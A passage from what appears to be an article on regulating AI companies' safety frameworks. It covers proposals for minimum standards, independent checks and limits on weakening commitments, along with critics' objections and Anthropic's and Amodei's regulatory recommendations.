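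Gallagher proposes dealing with the cause through minimum standards for what a framework contains, independent checks that companies follow it, and some barrier to weakening it. Her model is financial accounting, in which an expert private board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, under which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the methods. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued against detailed standards of this kind, saying the technology is changing too fast for officials to know which are best.

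The barrier to weakening promises would do harm if adopted alone. Fewer companies would make promises, and those that already had would feel more of the pressure Karnofsky described to find that their models were below the threshold. The barrier works only if every large developer must have a framework, so that none can protect itself by promising nothing.

In its scaling policy, Anthropic now recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, replied that such rules would let incumbents write the terms and shut out everyone else, and that Amodei had not explained who would control the regulator.
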